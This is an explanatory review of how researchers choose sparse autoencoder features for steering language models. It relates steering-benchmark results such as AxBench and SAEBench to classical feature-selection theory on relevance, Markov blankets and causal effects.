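# Criteria for choosing which internal features of a language model to steer

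## Features, steering and the selection problem

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and uses the last of them to predict the next piece of text. Steering means changing some of the intermediate numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights, so that the output becomes, for example, happier, less toxic or more faithful to a document the user supplied. One way to steer uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks the intermediate numbers into thousands of components called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. A researcher who wants to steer with features must choose one, or a few hundred, from the thousands available. Researchers usually do this by scoring every feature and taking the highest-ranked, and there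 are several scores to choose from.

### Activations and the residual stream

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector. The values of that vector at some point inside the model are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every layer adds its output to a running total that begins with the token's starting vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream.

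The residual stream carries information between layers without processing it. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds a result back, and that result stays there unless a later layer removes it. This makes the stream a convenient place to intervene, because a vector added at layer 12 is available to every later layer. It also makes the stream sensitive to error. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three sites in each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that errors in the residual stream hurt the model's predictions more than errors at the other two sites, probably because each sublayer supplies only a small fraction of the stream's contents.

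### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Individual coordinates inside a network, such as neurons, rarely have one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation, meaning that the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons. This can work because few properties are present at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a single sentence contains very few of the many concepts found across all the text on the internet.

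An SAE tries to recover those directions. Write $h$ for an activation vector with $n$ dimensions. The encoder turns it into a code $z$ with $M$ dimensions, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero and keeps the rest positive. In Gemma Scope it is JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. A feature is one dimension of the code, with an activation $z_i$ on each token and a decoder direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction is a fixed bias plus the sum of $z_i d_i$ over all features. Lieberum and colleagues call these dimensions latents, to distinguish them from the concepts the model may actually represent,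 but the steering literature mostly calls them features.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features, $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$. This objective does not measure sentiment, toxicity or the text the model goes on to write, so a feature can be excellent for reconstruction but useless for steering, and researchers have to identify the useful ones. Some SAEs are exceptions to this training method. For example, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tuned a few of its SAEs on the model's predictions.

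Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. Researchers make dictionaries large mainly because wider ones reconstruct better at a given level of sparsity. Gemma Scope offers 16,384 features at every layer of the 2B and 9B models (named for their approximate parameter counts, in billions), 131,072 at every layer of the 9B model, and about a million at a few layers. The 9B model has 42 layers, so its residual stream has about 5.5 million candidate features at the 131,072 width. In one group of Gemma Scope SAEs, about 50 features are active on an average token.

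### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering coefficient. With a single feature, $v$ is its decoder direction. Amplification means raising the feature's activation: an increase of $\delta$ in $z_i$ moves the decoder's output by exactly $\delta d_i$, the same change as adding the direction with $\alpha = \delta$. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplify in this way and pass the decoder's output on to the rest of the model. That substitution also brings in the SAE's reconstruction error. One remedy is a baseline run that encodes and decodes with no edit, as in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*,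 instead keep the error term, so that the edit is the only thing that changes.

Zero-ablation sets $z_i$ to zero, which adds $-z_i d_i$ to the activation. Mean-ablation replaces $z_i$ with a reference value $r_i$, which adds $(r_i - z_i)d_i$. The size of both edits depends on the prompt, because $z_i$ does. Zero-ablation therefore has no effect where the feature is inactive, whereas amplification makes an edit of the same size there as anywhere else.

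Ablation and steering can give different results for the same feature. If several features carry a behaviour, it survives the removal of any one of them, so ablation understates that feature's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering for this reason, since pushing the activation along a feature's direction shows its effect even when the feature belongs to a group. However, a strong push can take the activation outside the range the model normally produces, and the resulting effect may not reveal much about how the model uses the feature on ordinary text.

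### From prompts to a steering vector

Most selection methods follow the same procedure, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) calls statistical top-k selection. It starts with a property to control, called the attribute, and contrastive prompts, which are two sets of prompts or outputs, one with the attribute and one without. Anything else that differs between the sets will also affect the feature scores. When Guo and colleagues pooled prompts with different answers and lengths, those differences typically accounted for most of the weight that a linear predictor gave to a feature.

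The researcher runs both sets through the model and records every feature's activation at chosen token positions, such as the last token of the prompt or all tokens. *SteerCheck* (2026) and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) both cite work by Ye and colleagues in which the source of the recorded activations strongly affected steering success. The researcher must also choose where to apply the edit, which may not be where the activations were recorded. The SHAP study scores features at the last token, so it tests edits both at that token alone and at all tokens.

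The next step is to give each feature a relevance score. Liu and colleagues compare four scores: the difference in mean activation between the two sets, the difference in how often the feature is active, a combination that keeps features high on both, and the mutual information between the feature's activation and the model's behaviour. A recipe can also filter features without ranking them. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which studies models that control robots, includes an SAE baseline that discards features that are rarely active or about equally active in both classes, and keeps the rest.

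Once features are ranked, someone must choose $k$, the number to keep from the top. On Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues raised $k$ from 100 to 1,500 and measured success on three tasks: sentiment, detoxification, and knowledge conflicts, where a document contradicts what the model learned in training. For most methods success rose quickly and then levelled off, and no method kept improving. They also fixed $k$ at 100, kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from around ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets beat the original top 100. With that many draws a few wins may be luck, but the result gives little reason to treat rank near the cutoff as a measure of usefulness. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch between rank and usefulness in Gemma-2-9B, on a development set of 200 examples. Some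 single features steered better than the whole selected set, and in layer 30 the most useful feature ranked fairly low, so including it required a larger $k$ that also let in the weaker features above it.

Each selected feature still needs a sign and a coefficient. Liu and colleagues add the directions of features that are more active when the attribute is present, subtract those of features that are more active when it is absent, and weight each by its mean activation. A wrong sign can make a good feature appear to have no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on a small artificial model in which a feature matched its target but pointed the opposite way. The first version of the code pushed the feature in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero.

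The steering coefficient works well only within a narrow range. When Arad and colleagues pushed one feature too hard, the model wrote "school" over and over. They therefore chose the strength with the best ratio of steering success to perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. The SHAP study tests 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times a typical natural activation, then rescales for each feature, because some features are usually much more active than others.

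Most descriptions mention the layer last, but a researcher has to choose it before recording anything, or else repeat the whole procedure at several layers and compare the results. Finally, the steered model generates text and someone grades it, often with a benchmark that rates the presence of the attribute and the quality of the writing.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Any part of this process can cause a poor result, including confounded prompts, a badly chosen position, a flipped sign or a coefficient that was too weak. A fair test of a score therefore keeps the prompts, positions, SAE, layer, $k$, sign rule and grading the same and changes only the score. Steering strength is harder to hold constant because a sum of 500 directions is usually longer than a sum of 50, so the same $\alpha$ steers more strongly. The COAST baseline rescales every steering vector to length one for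 this reason. Tuning $\alpha$ separately for each score, by the same procedure, is also defensible.

The dispute over AxBench shows how easily the effect of feature selection can be confused with the effects of other experimental changes. Wu and colleagues published this steering benchmark in 2025 and found that SAEs performed well below prompting and several other methods. As Peng and colleagues summarise it, the procedure was to amplify the feature that best predicted a concept. Arad and colleagues replied that the features were poorly chosen, removed those with little measured effect on the output, and reported scores two to three times higher. But part of that increase appeared without the filter. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191; the rerun gave 0.293 with no filter and 0.546 with the strictest one. At layer 31, the reported score was 0.140, and the rerun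 gave 0.387 without the filter and 0.470 with it. Most of the gain at layer 31 therefore did not come from the filter, and Arad and colleagues suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable grader may be responsible. The filter also drops concepts whose feature fails the threshold, so the filtered and unfiltered averages cover different concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions to decide what each feature stands for. It also found SAEs much stronger than AxBench had reported, but still behind prompting.

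### Feature splitting

Feature splitting, in which a wide SAE dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, often complicates ranking. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with no general feature for punctuation. Larger dictionaries tend to make the problem worse. Related features can then receive very different scores. Liu and colleagues found low-ranked features whose directions were close to the direction that best separated the two classes, and they argue that a top-k cut misses useful members of such groups. A broad feature may also remain but fail to activate on some relevant inputs. For example, a feature for female names does not activate on "Lily" because a narrower feature activates instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this absorption and reports average rates of up to about 0.35 in one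 survey of dictionaries, with rates increasing with width and sparsity.

### Observational and interventional scores

Scores are either observational or interventional. Observational scores use only recorded activations and labels. Examples include differences in mean activation, correlations, mutual information, the weights of a linear predictor and symmetric KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). Interventional scores measure or estimate how the output changes when a feature is ablated or amplified. Guo and colleagues say the problem with common practice is that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional."

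Guo and colleagues give an example of the gap between a feature's observational rank and the effect of ablating it. After the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter of the size. They chose the example after their main analysis, so it shows that such a gap can occur but not how often.

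Observational scores are popular partly because they take little compute. One pass over the prompts yields the data for every feature. Ablating each of 131,072 features separately on 100 prompts would take about 13 million runs of the model, though skipping inactive features would reduce that number. Other ways of estimating features' effects take less compute than this. Arad and colleagues use a single run per feature on a neutral prompt, and a gradient calculation can estimate the effects of all features with one backward pass per prompt.

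Many observational scores come from classical feature selection, which counts a feature as relevant if it helps to predict a label, whereas a feature for steering has to change what the model writes. The choice of score seems to matter more in some cases than in others. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, their four scores gave success rates between 45 and 66 percent for sentiment on Llama-2-7B, but rates within about 1.3 percentage points of each other for knowledge conflicts on Gemma-2-2B. Success rates alone don't show whether the scores chose the same features, or which property of the chosen features caused any difference in success. A comparison of scores therefore has to establish both how far they disagree about which features to use and which score's choices steer best.

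## What "relevant" means in classical feature selection

Classical feature selection, the source of many observational scores, is the study in statistics and machine learning of which measurements to use when predicting a label. The measurements might be a patient's age and blood pressure, or the frequency of each word in an email, and the label might be a diagnosis or "spam". Researchers in this field call the measurements features or variables, but "variable" is clearer here because "feature" already means a dimension of an SAE. The definitions carry over to steering if the variable $X_i$ is one feature's activation and the label $Y$ is the presence of the attribute.

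*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes attempts to tell cancer patients from healthy people using 6,000 to 60,000 gene measurements and usually fewer than 100 patients. A researcher choosing among 131,072 SAE features with a few hundred prompts also has far fewer examples than features.

### Strong and weak relevance

Under the simplest definition, a variable is relevant if knowing its value changes the probability of the label, so that for some values $x_i$ and $y$

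$$P(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i) \neq P(Y=y)$$

Scores that rank features one at a time, such as mutual information or the difference in mean activation, measure some version of this dependence. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) showed that this definition and three others gave odd answers on one small example, and they argued for two degrees of relevance.

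Write $S_i$ for all the variables except $X_i$. Then $X_i$ is strongly relevant if some combination of values that can actually occur satisfies

$$P(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i, S_i=s_i) \neq P(Y=y \mid S_i=s_i)$$

In other words, $X_i$ adds information about the label even for someone who knows every other variable. $X_i$ is weakly relevant if it fails that test but passes it for some smaller set $S_i' \subset S_i$, which may be empty:

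$$P(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i, S_i'=s_i') \neq P(Y=y \mid S_i'=s_i')$$

A variable that fails both tests is irrelevant. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, explain the difference between strong and weak relevance through an ideal predictor that uses the full probability distribution. Removing a strongly relevant variable always makes this predictor worse, while removing a weakly relevant one can make it worse only after its substitutes are gone.

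### XOR and the exact duplicate

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin flips and $Y$ is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The probability that $Y=1$ remains 0.5 given either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, so a score computed for each variable separately is zero for both. Together, the two variables determine $Y$. Since $P(Y=1 \mid X_1=1, X_2=0)=1$ while $P(Y=1 \mid X_2=0)=0.5$, $X_1$ is strongly relevant, and by symmetry so is $X_2$.

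Now suppose $X_1$ is a coin flip, $X_2$ is an exact copy of it, and $Y$ agrees with both 90 percent of the time.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

Each copy predicts the label well, because $P(Y=1 \mid X_1=1)$ is 0.9 and the base rate is 0.5. But $P(Y=1 \mid X_1=1, X_2=1)$ is also 0.9, so $X_1$ adds nothing once $X_2$ is known. Both copies are only weakly relevant. A researcher who kept only the strongly relevant variables would discard both and lose all the information about $Y$. Ranking variables one at a time would put both copies at the top, so a redundant variable would take one of the top places.

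John and colleagues' example combines these two cases. It has five binary variables, where $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$, and the label is the XOR of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Here $X_1$ is strongly relevant, $X_2$ and $X_4$ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and $X_3$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant. Under the one-at-a-time definition, none of the five is relevant. Under another older definition, a variable is relevant if knowing its value changes the joint probability of the label and all the other variables. That makes all five relevant, including $X_3$ and $X_5$, which predict each other but not the label.

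Exact copies are unlikely in an SAE, but feature splitting can produce near-copies. In a wide dictionary, the other features may contain most of the information that any one feature provides about the attribute. Many useful features would then be only weakly relevant, and a feature that is strongly relevant in a small dictionary could become weakly relevant in a larger one. Strong relevance is also impossible to test directly at this scale, because the test requires the probability of the attribute given the exact activations of 131,071 other features.

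Near-copies of a variable can also be worth keeping. Guyon and Elisseeff consider two variables that separate two classes equally well, both with class averages of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the noise in the two variables is independent, averaging them keeps the class averages 2 apart but shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the pair predicts better than either variable alone. If the noise is identical, averaging gains nothing. Some versions of formulas such as mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) penalise every correlated pair, so they can discard variables that would have helped.

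### Markov blankets

The idea that some variables make others superfluous has an exact form. A set of variables $M$ is a Markov blanket of $Y$ if, for every set $V$ of the remaining variables,

$$P(Y \mid M, V) = P(Y \mid M)$$

An ideal predictor that has $M$ gains nothing from any other variable.

*Toward Optimal Feature Selection* (Koller and Sahami, 1996) uses blankets to decide which candidate variables to delete. A blanket of $X_i$ is a set of other variables that makes $X_i$ independent of everything outside the set, including the label. The procedure starts with all the variables and deletes any that has a blanket among those remaining. As Guyon and Elisseeff point out, a variable deleted for this reason stays unnecessary after later deletions. The procedure handles both hard cases correctly. In the duplicate example, each copy is a blanket of the other, so the procedure deletes one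 and keeps the other, which then has no blanket. In the XOR example, neither variable is a blanket of the other, so the procedure keeps both.

Markov blankets also connect relevance with cause and effect. In a chapter of Liu and Motoda's *Computational Methods of Feature Selection* (2008), Guyon, Aliferis and Elisseeff represent variables as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. They assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph's structure. Under that assumption, the strongly relevant variables form the unique Markov blanket of the label. These variables are the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. XOR and the exact duplicate both violate faithfulness. With the duplicate, either copy alone is a blanket of $Y$, although neither is strongly relevant.

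The same chapter reports that Koller and Sahami's algorithm was not guaranteed to find the true blanket and could not handle thousands of variables. Later algorithms processed 100,000 variables in a few hours, so the size of an SAE dictionary alone is no longer an obstacle. Their guarantees still require faithfulness and plentiful data, which a dictionary with many near-copies and a few hundred prompts do not provide.

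### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

All these definitions assume that the probability distribution is known. In practice, researchers choose variables using a limited sample, and Guyon and Elisseeff divide the methods for doing this into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter selects variables before anyone trains a predictor. The most common kind is a ranking, which scores each variable and sorts them by score. Rankings also work well with small samples. Guyon and Elisseeff suggest that the number of examples a ranking needs may grow only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant variables. However, a ranking that scores variables one at a time misses those that are informative only in combination, as in XOR.

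A wrapper trains the predictor on a candidate subset, estimates its accuracy on held-out data, and uses that accuracy as the subset's score. Since $n$ variables have $2^n$ subsets, researchers usually search greedily. Forward selection starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, while backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the least useful. John and colleagues estimate that a greedy search multiplies training time by a factor of up to order $n^2$. They also trained 25 times per subset to get a stable estimate of accuracy. At that rate, the first step of forward selection over 131,072 variables would take about 3.3 million training runs.

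Greedy forward search can also fail on the interactions that a wrapper is supposed to catch. Kohavi and John tested it with ID3, an algorithm that learns decision trees. Average accuracy rose from 84.5 to 86.7 percent on eight real datasets but fell from 86.1 to 76.5 percent on six artificial ones. Most of the artificial datasets depended on interactions, so adding any single variable often brought no improvement and the search stopped too early. Backward elimination can do better because it starts with all the variables, including those that interact. John and colleagues used it to reduce the error from 50 percent to zero on a task that extends XOR to five variables.

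Embedded methods select variables as part of training. A decision tree does this when it chooses a variable for each split, and some linear models do it through a penalty that drives most weights to zero. Embedded methods usually need less computation than wrappers because they don't retrain for every subset, and they can use all the data for training. But the selection is usually specific to one kind of predictor. Guyon and Elisseeff found that wrappers and embedded methods improved on simple rankings, though not always significantly, and they recommend trying a ranking as a baseline.

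Statistical top-$k$ selection for steering is a filter. The corresponding wrapper would steer with each candidate set and grade the resulting text, so the compute would go to generating text instead of training predictors. The knowledge-conflict study on Gemma-2-9B included a small version of this, with single-feature steering on 200 examples. An embedded method would learn the coefficients of all the features at once, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero.

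### Relevant variables that do not help, and irrelevant ones that do

Kohavi and John call a subset of variables optimal for a learning algorithm if the algorithm reaches its highest accuracy using that subset. Whether a variable belongs to an optimal subset depends on the algorithm, whereas its relevance depends only on the probability distribution.

Kohavi and John give an example with three independent coin flips in which the label is 1 if $X_3$ is 1 or if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1. All three variables are strongly relevant. But if an algorithm can only learn rules that join conditions with "and", its best rule is "$X_3$ is 1", which is correct in seven of the eight equally likely cases. Adding a condition on another variable makes the rule less accurate. An irrelevant variable can also be useful. A variable that always equals 1 is irrelevant under every definition, yet it helps a linear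 classifier whose threshold is fixed at zero, because its weight acts as an adjustable threshold. Kohavi and John think such cases are rare and that researchers should generally remove irrelevant variables.

A variable that correlates well with the label can even make the learned model worse. John and colleagues built a dataset in which four variables determine the label exactly and a fifth matches it 75 percent of the time. The fifth variable predicts the label best on its own, so decision-tree algorithms choose it for the first split. That split leaves too few examples in each branch to learn the correct rule. With the fifth variable removed, the algorithms find the correct tree.

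Steering is restricted in a similar way, because the usual method adds the same vector to every prompt, regardless of which other features are active. Suppose a model's output shows the attribute when exactly one of two features is active. Both features matter, but activating the first produces the attribute only when the second is inactive, and removes it otherwise. No fixed change to the first feature produces the attribute on every prompt, so a feature can be strongly relevant and still be a poor choice for this kind of steering.

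### Causes and effects of the label

Relevance in all these senses concerns prediction from data collected without intervention. Guyon, Aliferis and Elisseeff illustrate the limitation with time spent in bed, which predicts death because disease increases both. Forcing healthy people to stay in bed would not normally kill them. Most feature-selection algorithms would accept disease, time in bed and burial as predictors of death, without identifying disease as the cause.

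The authors write $P(Y \mid do(X_i))$ for the distribution of the label when an outside agent sets $X_i$. A variable is individually causally relevant if $P(Y \mid do(X_i)) \neq P(Y)$. They obtain strong and weak causal relevance by replacing $X_i$ with $do(X_i)$ in the earlier definitions. Only the direct causes of the label are strongly causally relevant, and the indirect causes are weakly so. Their main example is a graph of variables around lung cancer:

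| Variable | Relation to lung cancer | Predicts it? | In its Markov blanket? | Would changing it change lung cancer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Direct cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety | Indirect cause, through smoking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coughing | Effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allergy | Another cause of coughing | Only together with coughing | Yes | No |
| Other cancers | Share a genetic cause | Yes | No | No |

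Allergy is in the blanket because it is another possible cause of a cough. Among patients who cough, those without an allergy are more likely to have lung cancer. So a variable can belong to the best set of predictors even if changing it would not affect the label. Conversely, anxiety adds no predictive information once smoking is known, but reducing it might still reduce lung cancer.

*Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes a contest with four tasks that tested this distinction. Entrants received training data from an undisturbed system and had to predict the label in three test sets. One came from the same system, and in the other two an outside agent had manipulated some variables. The organisers again use lung cancer as an example. Stopping people from smoking may prevent it, but giving them cough medicine would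 not.

The chapter in Liu and Motoda also warns about variables that reflect how the data were collected. In one example, two substances in the blood together predict a disease, but the second has no connection with the disease. It is useful only because it reveals an error in the measuring instrument, which helps to correct the first measurement. Differences in length between contrastive prompts can be a similar artifact.

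### Three questions about a feature

For a feature inside a language model, the word "relevant" can refer to three different properties, each with its own classical counterpart.

| Question | Closest classical notion | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature predict the attribute? | Individual, strong or weak relevance | Recorded activations and labels |
| Does the model use the feature? | Causal relevance, with the feature removed | Ablation on prompts where it is active |
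| Does pushing the feature produce the attribute? | Causal relevance under that push, and usefulness | Amplification, followed by grading of the text |

A feature can predict the attribute without the model using it to produce the attribute, just as coughing predicts lung cancer without causing it. The model can also use a feature that doesn't produce the attribute when pushed. Suppose the output shows the attribute only when features A and B are both active. Ablating A then removes the attribute, so the model uses A, but pushing A has no effect on prompts where B is inactive. If either feature is enough, ablating A changes nothing while B is active, but pushing A produces the attribute on prompts where both were inactive. Whether pushing a feature produces the attribute is closest to what someone choosing features for steering needs to know.

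Changing one feature at a time doesn't solve the XOR problem either, because gains on some prompts and losses on others can average out to zero. Researchers can detect this by recording the effect on each prompt before averaging, an option medical researchers rarely have.

The analogy with classical feature selection is weakest when it comes to experiments. Guyon, Aliferis and Elisseeff wanted to infer causes from observational data because experiments on people or economies are often costly, unethical or infeasible. These obstacles are weaker for a language model whose activations are accessible. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit, keeping everything else identical, whereas no doctor can observe the same patient both smoking and not smoking over the same years. The main remaining reason to rely on observational scores is the computation that experiments require.

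Even when experiments are easy, researchers still have to choose which one to run. According to the chapter, proving the absence of a causal effect would in principle require trying every possible manipulation. A feature can be ablated, or pushed by many different amounts at different token positions. A null result from one manipulation doesn't rule out an effect from another.

The label is also harder to place in a causal graph than a diagnosis is. In a contrastive dataset, it often describes text the model has read, while steering is meant to change text the model has not yet written. A feature that responds to happy text is an effect of the happiness in that text, and may or may not cause happiness in the output. Recording activations while the model writes does not remove the ambiguity, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A feature active halfway through a happy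 reply could have helped make it happy, or could just be responding to the happy words already there.

Usefulness is also harder to define for steering. Kohavi and John could judge a set of variables by classification accuracy alone. No single measure is enough to judge a set of steering features, because the same intervention can produce the intended attribute and make the rest of the text worse.

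## How steering success is measured

A relevance score amounts to a forecast of an experiment: a researcher amplifies the feature, the model writes, and a grader rates the text. Suppose the researcher tries several coefficients for feature $i$ on a few development prompts and keeps the best one, $\hat{\alpha}_i$. The outcome is the average grade on a separate set of test prompts $T$:

$$U_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} u\big(y_i(x, \hat{\alpha}_i)\big)$$

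Here $y_i(x, \alpha)$ is the text the model writes after prompt $x$ when the researcher adds $\alpha d_i$ to the activation, and $u$ is the grade. A relevance score predicts steering success to the extent that features with higher scores have higher $U_i$. The definition also works for a set of $k$ features.

The difficult part of measuring steering success is deciding how to grade the responses. A model steered towards happiness may write a cheerful paragraph that ignores the user's question, so the grade has to cover relevance to the instruction and fluency as well as the target attribute. Side effects on other behaviour, such as worse arithmetic, usually need a separate test because they rarely show up in the steered responses. How well the evaluation tests generalisation depends mostly on the choice of prompts, since new topics or formats are a harder test than new prompts of a familiar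 kind.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, combine attribute success, relevance and fluency into one score. Their attributes, which they call concepts, come from a language model's descriptions of Gemma Scope features. They sampled 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The descriptions often concern particular words and miss broader abstractions, so AxBench may be less informative about an attribute like faithfulness to a document.

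For each concept, the steered model responds to ten general instructions in up to 128 tokens. A second language model then gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$u = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

A response scores zero unless it gets at least 1 on all three ratings, in which case it scores 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

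The steering coefficient is a factor multiplied by a typical maximum activation. For an SAE feature, that maximum is the largest recorded activation. For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues try 14 factors, choose the one that scores best on five of the ten instructions, and report its score on the other five. The table gives averages over the four sites. Detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a random text without it.

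| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-in-means steers without an SAE, using the average activation vector on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. In concept-by-concept comparisons, it beat the SAE feature about 60 percent of the time, with ties counted as half a win. Prompting won more than 90 percent of its comparisons.

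An average of 0.165 is very low on this scale. The smallest nonzero score is 1, so at most about one response in six got a nonzero rating on all three counts. Differences between SAE methods at this level mostly reflect how often steering works at all, rather than how well it works when it does.

Comparing the two SAE rows directly tests a relevance score. In the first, the concept comes from the feature's own description, so there is no ranking. In the second, Wu and colleagues computed the AUROC of every feature on 144 labelled examples and chose the feature with the highest. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe had nearly the best detection score but steered worse than either SAE method.

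Later researchers have often kept the AxBench ratings but changed the features or the settings, as Arad and colleagues did with their filter. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same three ratings to 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between interpretability and steering. They tried six factors instead of 14 and tested each SAE on a different list of 100 concepts, drawn from its own features, so their scores are not directly comparable with the originals.

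### SAEBench

AxBench compares ways of steering. Many other benchmarks compare SAEs by fixing the rule for choosing features and seeing which SAE does best. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight such measures, several of which involve choosing features for a concept.

Sparse probing measures whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. Karvonen and colleagues average each feature's activation over the tokens of a text. Each feature's relevance score is the difference in mean activation between texts with and without the concept, and they select the $k$ features with the largest differences. They then train a classifier on those features and report its accuracy on new texts. Because they don't edit the model, this accuracy measures only detection.

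Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) both ablate features and measure the effect on a linear classifier, or probe, that reads the SAE's output. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, rank the features by attribution. For feature $i$ and concept $c$ this is

$$I(i,c) = (d_i \cdot p_c)(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-})$$

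where $p_c$ is the weight vector of a probe for the concept, and $\bar{z}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_i^{-}$ are the feature's mean activations with and without it. The second factor is the same difference in means that sparse probing uses. The first is how strongly the feature's decoder direction moves the probe. A feature with a large difference in means still scores zero if its direction is at right angles to the probe.

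In one SCR task, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It therefore learns gender along with profession. The researcher zero-ablates the features with the largest absolute attribution to a gender probe, then tests the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

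with $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy before and after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. A score of 1 means that ablation removed all the damage from the biased training data.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several related classes, such as five professions, with a probe for each, and doesn't need a biased dataset. The researcher ablates the features with the highest attribution to one class. The score is the average drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the other classes, so it is high when the ablation lowers accuracy only for the targeted class.

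Neither test runs the rest of the language model, so removing gender from a classifier's input doesn't show that the model would write differently. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) would also be a poor way to compare relevance scores. Attribution uses the same kind of probe that the ablation is meant to damage, so it would have an advantage over mutual information, for example, even if the two steered equally well.

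SCR and TPP also may not measure SAE quality well. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. TPP with 50 ablated features averaged 0.094, but scores from two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. SCR with ten ablated features ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of them. Sparse probing did better. Its accuracy on tasks that mixed learned and unlearned features had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 with SAE quality. A newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable test in the audit.

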